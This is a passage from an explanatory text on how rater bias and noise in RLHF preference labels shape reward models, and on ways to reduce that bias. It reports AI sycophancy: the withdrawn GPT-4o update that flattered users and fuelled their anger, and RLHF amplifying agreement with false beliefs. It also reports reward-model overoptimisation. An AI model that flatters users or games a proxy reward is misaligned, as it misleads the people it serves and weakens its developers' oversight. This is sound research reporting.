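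Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that show this pattern. The researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human judgment and optimised against another reward model that only approximated it. The approximate score kept rising after the large model's score had started to fall. Shared rater bias can cause this kind of failure, but so can a reward model's own errors on unfamiliar responses.

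### Random errors shrink the signal, shared errors add a false one

Careless or undecided raters affect training differently from biased ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, the share of labels for A changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)p$$

Like raters who have no view, random flips weaken a preference but don't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The table compares 20% random flips with a shared bias of 0.4 towards response B. A positive number means the reward model scores A higher.

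| What happened to the labels | Learned gap when A and B are equally good | Learned gap when A is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 0 | 0.57 |
| Shared bias | -0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both | -0.24 | 0.35 |

Random flips and a shared bias do about the same damage when response A is better. When the two responses are equally good, random flips do no damage, but the bias creates a preference where there should be none. Random flips shrink the reward gaps between responses, and a developer can partly make up for this by lowering the penalty $\beta$, because smaller gaps with a smaller penalty lead to much the same model. Lowering $\beta$ makes the problem worse when the raters share a bias.

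Many errors fall between these extremes because raters share them with their own team but not with everyone. A supervisor might tell one team that thorough answers are best, while another team hears that users are busy. The standard formula for the effective number of independent raters, given $N$ raters in groups of $n$ whose labels have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

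With a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Adding 9,000 people to the same five groups would raise this only to about 50, while spreading the original 1,000 over 100 groups of ten would raise it to about 526. A developer who wants to average out such errors should therefore add more groups before adding more people to existing ones.

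With 48 effective raters, the standard error of a vote share is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters. So a feature that people in general are indifferent to could easily win 57% of the labels because of which teams the developer hired. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that share would multiply the odds of the feature by about 17. These figures are only illustrations because, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has measured the correlation between raters in RLHF. They raised the issue for their untested hypothesis about distressed raters, but it applies to anything that members of a team share.

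### What happens when researchers swap the labels

Wu, whose study of choice blindness appeared earlier, also measured how much random label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu took Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on comparisons with the original labels.

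The average gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses fell by half when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Under the random-flip formula, a perfectly fitted model should lose half its gap at 25% or less. The smaller model fits that prediction. The larger one lost half its gap at a higher rate than predicted, though its figure is interpolated between tests at 30% and 50%. These percentages exclude errors already in the original labels, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%, so the total error rate was higher.

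The damage had little effect on accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The formula predicts this, because random flips shrink the gaps but mostly preserve the order, and accuracy depends only on the order. The model's predictions also became less confident without becoming confidently wrong. Even so, swapping 10% of labels changed the model's verdict on 11% of test pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, since some verdicts became right as others became wrong.

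Accuracy is an even worse check on bias that raters share because, as in OpenAI's test of generalisation, the raters who label the test pairs may have the same bias.

It also mattered which labels Wu swapped. The table shows how often the smaller model's verdicts differed from those of the model trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
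| The 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps | 23% |
| The 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal. Wu argues that reward models learn most from close pairs, which are also the pairs on which raters are least likely to have a settled view. The result is still surprising, because raters should split almost evenly on responses that are really close, and reversing a nearly even split should change little. Perhaps a small gap in the reward model's scores is a poor sign that raters found the choice hard. Swapping every close pair also reverses more labels than raters with no view would, since choosing at random reverses only about half.

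Wu then tested whether weaker reward models lead to worse responses, using best-of-N selection. In this method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Wu used 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and judged the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. By that measure, responses improved less as more labels were swapped, and with half the labels swapped, selection was no better than picking at random. Yet every reward model gave its own selected responses higher scores as N grew. Those rising scores are not evidence of better responses, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always above the highest of two, even if the scores are meaningless.

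The judge in this test was a reward model trained on the same raters' labels, so the test can't show whether people would have noticed the difference. Wu also did not train a language model with reinforcement learning.

More importantly, random swaps imitate unstable or careless raters, not raters who share a bias, so the experiments can't show how much shared bias a reward model tolerates. As the lists and bold text showed, a rule such as "up to 16% bad labels is tolerable" would be badly wrong for a consistent preference.

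One of Wu's results makes the distinction less clear. Random errors can make a reward model rely more on a surface feature, which the simple formula doesn't predict. As the share of randomly swapped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between a response's reward and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. When half the labels were swapped, they carried no information, yet the model still tended to rank longer responses higher (rank correlation of 0.39).

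### When training increases agreement

Raters modestly favour responses that agree with the user, as the previous section described. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into more agreement with false beliefs. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the notation used above, the share of endorsing responses changes by

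$$\text{change in share} = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta}}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that the endorsing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$.

Gentle training favors the kind of response with the higher average reward, but under strong training the highest-scoring responses dominate, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half the starting responses endorse the false belief, each with a reward of 1, and the other half correct it. Of the corrections, 90% are clumsy and have a reward of 0, while 10% are excellent and have a reward of 3. The endorsements have the higher average reward (1 versus 0.3), so gentle training with $\beta = 2$ raises their share to 55%. Stronger training with $\beta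 = 0.5$ makes the excellent corrections much more common and reduces the share of endorsements to 15%.

Shapira and colleagues also showed that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds with which raters choose an endorsement over a correction. This average can be negative even when raters choose endorsements more often. If 90% of endorsements beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time, raters will choose endorsements in 54% of comparisons. But the absurd endorsements lose so heavily that the average log-odds falls just below zero, so gentle training would slightly reduce agreement. Win counts like those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues are therefore only suggestive evidence of whether training will increase or reduce agreement.

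Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher rewards to responses that agree with the user than to factual ones. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that went along with the user had the higher average reward.

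The reward models favoured agreeing with a mistake on many prompts, but random scoring would do so on about half of all prompts, so overall these models tended to favour correction. The reason they sometimes favoured agreement is also uncertain. They had at most about 7 billion parameters and may have been too small to identify the right answer. According to the paper, the instruction to support the user may also have produced a more encouraging or assertive style that the reward models scored highly regardless of content. The experiment did not examine the raters' labels, so it can't show that rater bias was responsible.

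The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different model's responses. Selecting from more responses increased agreement on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward had favoured correction. This supports the theory, but a different result would have been surprising because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the responses. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. That comparison is closer to real practice, but it involved only one pair of models and did not isolate the effect of rewarding agreement.

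Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ for endorsements}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ for corrections}}\right)$$

They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this penalty changes the trained model least. If flattery is replaced by agreement in the worked example, the penalty is exactly 0.4, which cancels the bias. But the penalty only keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, so a model that endorsed 30% of false beliefs before training would still do so afterwards. It also requires software that can tell when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it, and a model in training may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the software doesn't detect. The researchers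 did not test the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge responses to their own prompts, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that shares it. This would fit the larger preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's users and would make feedback from a chatbot's own users especially risky.

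### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly on such feedback. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the problem. In a shorter statement days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

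In its fuller account, OpenAI said that several changes in the update may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

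A small change in weighting can be enough for this. Suppose the main signal takes 0.2 points off a flattering response and user feedback adds 0.4. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user feedback has 30%, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.02. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.04. With $\beta$ at 0.02 and flattery in 30% of responses before training, training reduces that share to 14% under the first weighting and raises it to 76% under the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones, but they show how a model's behaviour could change sharply even if no signal is new or extreme.

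User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead because of the users' response. If users favour agreeable answers, then in a trial of what they like, they will approve the same fault that training on their ratings produced.

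User feedback was therefore probably one cause, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and reported no experiment that removed the thumbs-up reward but kept the other changes. Each change had looked good separately, but this is weak evidence that the feedback signal was harmless, because the checks did not measure sycophancy. The case also provides little evidence about paid raters, who did not supply these ratings and, by OpenAI's account, were not to blame. Users choose whether to give thumbs-up ratings, usually rate a reply to their own message, and don't compare two responses side by side.

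## Collecting better labels: blinding, randomisation and rater training

Keeping a bias out of preference labels is easier than removing it later, and the simplest precaution is to hide information that might sway the rater.

### What blinding can and cannot hide

People's opinion of a text depends heavily on who they think wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers compare human-written passages with AI versions. One group saw no labels, another correct labels, and a third swapped labels. The table shows how often each group preferred the passage a person actually wrote.

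| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopedia entry | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

In the rephrasing task, labelling one passage as human and the other as AI shifted the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores by about 0.7, enough to turn an even split into 67 to 33.

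Labels may raise ratings for human authors more than they lower ratings for AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated arguments highest when the label named a human author (3.90 on average), while ratings with an AI label (3.14) did not differ significantly from those in the control group (3.02). These averages cover only participants who correctly identified their label. Similarly, in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), AI advice scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label.

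A rater usually compares two AI responses, so these studies don't show how much labelling one "Claude" and the other "ChatGPT" would affect the rater's choice. But hiding the names takes almost no effort. Developers can also hide other information, with varying success.

| Information | How to hide it | What may still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote a response | Remove names and use the same layout for both | Style, loading time, or a response that mentions its maker |
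| The hypothesis | Don't say which version the developer hopes will win | Worked examples, or an obvious difference between the responses |
| The client | Hire through a vendor that withholds the name | Guidelines, or a model's familiar style |
| Other raters' answers | Collect every judgment before any discussion | Chat rooms, suggested labels, feedback on test items |
| The user's stated opinion | Delete it from the prompt | Responses that refer to it |

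Raters can't be fully blinded to what the developer wants, because guidelines always reveal some of it. Deleting the user's opinion from the prompt works only when the best answer doesn't depend on that opinion, as with an explanation of how vaccines work.

Style is the hardest thing to hide from raters. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes software trained to recognise models from 10,000 texts by each. It told nearly every pair of models apart more than 90% of the time, and many pairs of chat models 99% of the time. People are worse at this. Zhu and colleagues' workers did no better than chance at spotting the human text in two of three tasks, and were right 57% of the time in the third, which used summaries. But those workers judged only a few texts each, and someone who has rated one company's model for months may recognise it at once.

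Blinding also can't stop a preference that comes from the text itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether eight LLM judges favoured their own answers to 200 medical questions. With the names hidden, they favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 places in the ranking. Revealing the names reduced this bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

A developer can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess which model wrote each response, but only after they have made their choice. Zhu and colleagues asked their unlabelled group to guess first, which may have made those workers think about the source when they chose. Blinding should also cover the staff who settle disputed labels, since they may judge a response more leniently if they know it came from the company's new model.

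A developer can keep suggestions from influencing raters by collecting each judgment before showing any help. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two actions by an AI assistant, such as two drafts of an email, and mark whether each leaked private information. Raters submitted their labels and an explanation before seeing an AI-written list of what each draft contained, and could then revise their answers. The list might still sway the revised labels, but a developer who keeps both versions can measure how much.

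### Anonymous voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known use of blinding in AI evaluation. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe how it works. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. The operators chose comparisons because they couldn't hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading standard. They use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking.

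To protect anonymity, the operators filter out conversations that contain words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", which removes votes from people who asked the models who they were. The filter can't catch someone who recognises a model's style. The operators also proposed a test for suspicious voters, which compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It should catch someone who always votes for one company's models, but mild loyalty to a company would be hard to distinguish from a preference for its models' answers.

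Visitors receive no guidelines or pay from a developer, which removes many of the demand cues in an ordinary labelling job. But they judge answers to their own prompts, so the site can't hide the user's opinion from the rater.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar system, except that users can skip a comparison only before the responses appear, so they can't avoid the pairs they find difficult. Scale AI also found that, even with model names hidden, users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load, perhaps because they thought the model was thinking harder. Scale AI adjusts for loading time afterwards, along with length and formatting, but a site could also hide the difference by showing neither response until both are ready.

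Even perfectly blind votes can produce a misleading ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also found that OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the maximum for some other developers, and that the site had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

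They asked the operators to publish every score permanently, cap the number of private versions, and retire open and proprietary models at the same rate. They also wanted the site to choose pairs by how much new votes would reduce uncertainty, and to list all retired models.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It promised to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. It did not promise to publish the scores of unreleased versions.

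Some of the dispute is about definitions. Arena objected to the claim that open models received only about 9% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. The 9% covered only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download brings Singh and colleagues' figure to 38.6%.

A more important disagreement is over the effect of private testing. Arena estimated that the best of 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. A rough calculation supports this. If 50 identical versions each receive 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, their scores will have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score will be about 14 points too high by chance. Fresh votes reduce this inflation, as Arena said, and counting only votes cast after release would remove it.

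But the versions may really differ. If one wins because it flatters voters or writes longer answers, it will keep its lead in fresh votes. Arena said that any sizeable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That is true if voters reward quality, but if they share a bias, private testing works like the best-of-N selection described earlier, with voters in place of the reward model, and favours versions that exploit the bias. In response to the operators' first reply, the blogger Simon Willison argued that hiding the losing scores encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful information about their models.

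Singh and colleagues also estimated that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is weaker evidence about human voters because, as Arena pointed out, an LLM judge decided those wins on a fixed set of 500 prompts.

### Asking people what the developer seems to want

Hiding the model's name doesn't remove cues in the guidelines. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes a method that developers can use to find those cues. The researcher shows people the room, equipment and instructions for an experiment without running it. These people then answer as they think a real participant would. If their answers match the real results, the real participants could have guessed what the researcher expected.

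A developer could give its real guidelines to people from the same pool as its raters, show them pairs of equally good responses, and ask which ones the developer hopes raters will choose. Suppose 80 out of 100 people pick the warmer response, but only 55 out of another 100 do so after reading guidelines without the worked examples. The examples evidently lead people to think the developer likes warmth, and the developer can replace them before paying for any labels.

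Quasi-controls can't show that the real raters acted on the suggestion. Orne insisted that they "can never prove" that demand caused a result, because people may guess the expected answer and still give it for their own reasons.

Developers could also question raters after the work. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" in such interviews. Participants who admit they saw through the study may be disqualified, and the researcher doesn't want to lose their data, so both avoid the subject. Raters who hope for more work have a similar reason to keep quiet. Orne suggested that someone other than the experimenter ask the questions. For raters, this should be someone with no say over their next contract.

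### Putting bounds on the effect of demand

Interviews and guesses can reveal a cue but not the size of its effect. To measure the effect, a developer has to change what raters believe and see how much their choices change.

Orne describes a lie-detector experiment with Lawrence Gustafson in which a demand cue changed a physical reaction that researchers often assume people can't control, without anyone being told how to behave. One group heard that only psychopaths and habitual liars could fool the machine, and another heard that intelligent, mature people could. The first group presumably wanted the machine to catch them, and the second wanted to beat it. After one trial, the experimenter told half of each group that the machine had caught them. On the next trial, people who hadn't got the result they wanted gave larger skin responses than people who had.

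The bounding design of de Quidt and colleagues turns this idea into a measurement. One group receives a nudge towards a higher answer and another towards a lower one. Let $a$ be the average answer people would give if they had no wish to please the researcher, and let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be the averages in the two nudged groups. If the nudges are strong enough, then

$$a^- \leq a \leq a^+$$

In the invented example below, 5,000 raters each choose between a warm and a blunt response of similar quality. The developer randomly divides them into five groups of 1,000. All groups read the same guidelines, and four also receive a nudge.

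| Added statement | Share choosing the warm response |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The developer expects raters to choose blunt responses more than they normally would | 54% |
| The developer expects raters to choose warm responses more than they normally would | 63% |
| Choosing blunt responses more often would do the developer a favour | 43% |
| Choosing warm responses more often would do the developer a favour | 72% |

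Based on the weak nudges, between 54% and 63% of raters would choose the warm response if nobody were trying to please the developer. Sampling error widens this range by about three points at each end, but even the low end, about 51%, is still a majority. The strong nudges give a range of 43% to 72%, so we can't tell from them whether a majority would choose the warm response.

Even the narrower range leaves the effect of training very uncertain. It corresponds to a reward gap of 0.16 to 0.53. With the penalty $\beta$ at 0.1 and rewards on the same scale, training would multiply the odds of a warm response by between 5 and about 200.

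The bounds depend on two assumptions. The first is that the nudges work in the intended direction on average. The developer can check this against the group that received no nudge, whose 58% lies between the nudged groups' 54% and 63%. Raters who move against the nudge matter only if they outweigh the others.

The second assumption is that the nudges are strong enough to cancel the guidelines' existing influence. Nobody can check this directly. Suppose only 45% of raters would choose the warm response on their own judgment, and the guidelines have pushed this up to 58%. The weak nudge lowers it only to 54%, so the true figure lies outside the range and the developer wrongly concludes that most raters prefer warmth. The range from the strong nudges would have included the true figure. Nudges also fail to cancel the guidelines' influence if raters don't read them, so the developer should ask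 raters afterwards what they remember.

The developer can also use bounds to test a comparison, such as whether raters like warmth more in replies about grief than in replies about tax.

| Type of question | Weak nudge towards blunt | Weak nudge towards warm |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | 62% | 70% |
| Tax | 46% | 56% |

In the worst case, demand effects raised the grief figure and lowered the tax figure, so the smallest possible difference is the low figure for grief minus the high figure for tax, or 6 points. The largest is 70 minus 46, or 24 points. Under the same two assumptions, raters actually want more warmth in replies about grief than in replies about tax.

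To use bounding, a developer would have to keep the nudged labels out of its training data and pay for new groups of raters for every feature it wanted to test. De Quidt and colleagues (2026) recommend bounding when doubts remain after good design. It also makes sense only when the developer wants raters' own opinions rather than their reading of company policy.

### Order, repeated items and answer options

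Showing each pair in a random left-right order takes almost no effort and is enough to handle the small position effects described earlier. If position adds 0.13 to a response's score and one response is better by 1, the better response's share falls only from 73.1% to 73.0% under random order.

Eckman and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each rater. This keeps any one sequence from affecting everyone, though it doesn't remove order effects. It is incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses each new item according to what would be most useful for training the model.

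Repeating some pairs later, with the sides reversed, shows how often raters contradict themselves or choose by position. With only a few repeats, the estimate for any one rater is imprecise. If a rater picks the same response in 16 of 20 repeated pairs, their true rate of consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Across 50 raters, 20 repeats each would give a fairly precise average.

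Repeated material can also reveal drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena between models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024.

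People were apparently getting harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Chen and colleagues found the same rise when they followed individual voters, so new voters don't fully explain it. However, they identified voters by internet address, which several people may share. The data also did not include the prompts, so voters may have asked harder questions in ways that the available measures of difficulty missed.

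The drift could mislead a developer that uses "both are bad" to decide which responses are acceptable. Chen and colleagues corrected for it by using unchanged models as a reference. If rejections of other unchanged models rise by five points, a five-point rise for the model under study is probably due to the voters. This reduced the average monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19. The correction works only if old models stay in circulation, which is another reason to worry that Arena retires so many of them.

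A "both are bad" option also makes ties less ambiguous, since a tie can mean that both answers are good, both are bad, or the rater has no view. Scale AI splits ties into "both good" and "both bad", but neither option suits a rater who has no view.

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to let people decline to give an opinion. Some fear that people will use the option to avoid thinking, while others say that forcing an opinion produces bad data. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 3% of raters used a "don't know" option, and the other labels hardly changed. Some of the other raters may also have had no view but not wanted to admit it. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study expressed no preference in about 20% of comparisons of chatbot responses, so the option may matter more in preference labelling.

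Dropping "no preference" answers makes a weak preference look stronger. Suppose 36 of 100 raters prefer response A, 24 prefer B and 40 have no preference. If the developer drops the 40, A wins 60% of the remaining votes and the learned gap is 0.41. If the developer instead counts each of the 40 as half a vote for A and half for B, A gets 56% and the gap is 0.24.

### Separate questions and shorter sessions

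Asking about each attribute separately makes it harder for raters to stop at the first reasonable answer. Eckman and colleagues report that models trained on hate-speech labels collected on separate screens outperformed models trained on labels collected on a single screen. But a run of yes-or-no questions can encourage people to keep saying yes. Separate questions also don't prevent halo effects, because the same person still answers all of them.

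Raters also need enough information to answer. Tamber and colleagues asked whether each draft leaked private details and whether it left out something relevant. Raters agreed about 78% of the time on leaks and 76% on omissions. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.56 on leaks and 0.12 on omissions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low figure for omissions mainly to their rarity, which makes chance agreement high. However, raters also never saw the emails and calendar entries that the assistant had read. They mostly noticed an omission when the other draft included the missing detail, so their answers depended partly on what the two drafts happened to contain.

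After trying their screen on three groups of five people, Tamber and colleagues reduced the workload to six items per session. Such limits make sense because survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. Eckman and colleagues also cite a study in which raters flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive later in the task. The study's design couldn't show why, and nobody appears to have tested how many chatbot comparisons people can make before their judgment suffers. However, short sessions don't give people much practice in applying the guidelines.

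### Training raters to use the same standard

Psychologists developed frame-of-reference training for people who assess job performance. The trainer defines each quality and describes behaviour that deserves a low, middling or high score. Trainees then score practice examples, compare their scores with the experts' agreed scores, and hear the reasons for any the experts gave. To train people who rate chatbot responses, a trainer might show them a fluent answer that contains a false date and explain why it deserves 2 out of 7 for accuracy and 6 for clarity.

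An older method, rater error training, warned raters against mistakes such as leniency and halo. *The effects of frame-of-reference and rater error training* (1990) summarises research showing that these warnings can introduce new biases. For example, a rater trying to avoid halo might give uneven scores to a response that is good on every criterion.

In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, with more than four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, although the benefit depends on how researchers measure accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was differential accuracy, or how well a rater's scores follow real differences between people on each quality. This is encouraging for preference labels, which depend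 on differences between responses.

According to *Rater training*, many studies of such training lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. Its own experiment used a stricter control group and still found that repeated practice ratings made people more accurate. But Maniar's randomised trial with 47 surgeons, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, found no significant benefit for assessments of suturing and knot-tying, though a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate one. There appears to be no comparable trial with people who rate chatbot responses. The closest evidence comes from the grid-world experiments described earlier, in which the effects of training did not always carry over to a new game.

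AI developers publish little about how they calibrate raters. The 2019 project that gave raters about 100 of the researchers' own comparisons came fairly close to frame-of-reference training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI relied on screening, long guidelines and a chat room. Tamber and colleagues, some of whom work at the software company ServiceNow, gave raters guidelines and one practice example. They then used a language model to flag vague explanations and removed all the work of raters they confirmed were careless.

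Their raters agreed on the better draft 78% of the time, but this isn't good evidence that the preparation worked, because two other steps probably raised agreement. The researchers had kept only pairs on which at least two of three LLM judges agreed about the better draft, and they dropped labels that raters had marked "unsure".

### Agreement on the wrong standard

Frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate by bringing their scores closer to the experts' targets. If the targets are wrong, the training will make the labels worse while making raters agree more. If a developer's experts overrate long answers, for example, the training could teach every rater to do the same.

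Training can also remove disagreements that the developer ought to keep. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt career advice and 40% prefer warm advice. Two untrained raters will agree 52% of the time, and a reward model will learn a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of bluntness. After training with targets that favour warmth, 95% of raters choose the warm response. Agreement rises to about 90%, and the reward model learns a gap of 2.9 in favour of warmth. That is fine if the raters' job is to apply the developer's policy, but not if it is to show what people prefer.

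The objection is much weaker when a question has a right answer. Nobody needs to preserve disagreement about whether a date is wrong, and raters who learn to check dates will produce better labels. Safety policy is a mixed case, because raters need to learn what the rules say, but whether the rules are good is a question for people who haven't learned to apply them.

A developer can test whether training improves raters' accuracy, changes their taste, or both by having trained and untrained raters judge the same pairs. Some pairs should contain a verifiable factual error, while others should differ only in taste. If the trained raters catch more errors but choose between warm and blunt advice as the untrained raters do, the training has improved their accuracy without changing their taste. If their taste has also changed, the developer should use the untrained group's labels for questions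 of taste.

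## Correcting labels by statistics or replacing raters with models

When the data already contains biased labels, a developer can try to correct them statistically or replace the human raters with a language model. But if all raters share a taste for some feature, neither approach can separate that taste from quality using the labels alone.

### Why labels alone cannot reveal a shared bias

As before, suppose that the reward a response earns from raters is its quality plus a bias for some feature, such as warmth ($f = 1$ for warm responses and 0 for others). For any number $c$,

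$$q + bf = (q + cf) + (b - c)f$$

On the right-hand side, warm responses are better by $c$ and raters' bias toward them is smaller by $c$. The total is the same, so raters make every choice with the same probability. If they pick a warm response over a blunt one 60% of the time, all three rows below fit that rate equally well.

| Quality advantage of the warm response | Shared bias towards warmth | Share choosing the warm response |
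|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| -0.3 | 0.7 | 60% |

More labels would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't help to choose between the rows.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this for raters whose biases differ. If the raters have judged enough of the same pairs, the labels determine how far apart their biases are, but not the average bias. Suppose one rater picks the warm response 60% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time. The second rater's bias is higher by 0.6 in log-odds, but the two biases could be 0 and 0.6, or 0.4 and 1.0. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) offers a proof that a reward model can remove biases nobody has identified, but the proof assumes that no irrelevant feature influences every rater, which rules out a shared bias.

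To measure a bias that raters share, a developer needs information from outside the labels. If fact-checkers confirm that the warm and blunt responses in a set are equally accurate, but raters judge the warm ones more accurate, the difference is bias. Experts can provide a similar check if they don't share the raters' taste.

Randomly varying a feature such as warmth, as in the experiments proposed earlier for halo effects, shows how much the feature itself affects ratings, but not whether raters are right to value it. Some features clearly don't affect quality, such as the name signed to an answer, but for warmth or length, the developer has to decide how much of the effect counts as quality.

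Outside information can also help find individual bad labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset to favour longer responses, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They then estimated how much each training label affected a reward model's performance on separate validation data. This identified the flipped labels better than any other method they tried. But if the validation labels have the same bias as the training labels, biased labels will seem to improve the reward model.

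### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Most statistical models of rater reliability build on a model that Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true answer and gives each rater a set of error rates, such as how often the rater says "tie" when A is better. The software can start from the majority vote and calculate how often each rater departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

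Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two raters who are right 60% of the time pick B. A majority vote favours B. But if A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

so the model gives A an 80% chance of being the right answer.

This calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. When raters share a bias, the model can overestimate their accuracy because they agree with each other. Suppose three of five raters always pick the longer response, the other two always pick the better one, and the longer response is better in 80% of pairs. The model fits these ratings best by treating the longer response as correct in every pair. It then estimates that the three raters who pick by length are always right and that the other two are wrong 20% of the time.

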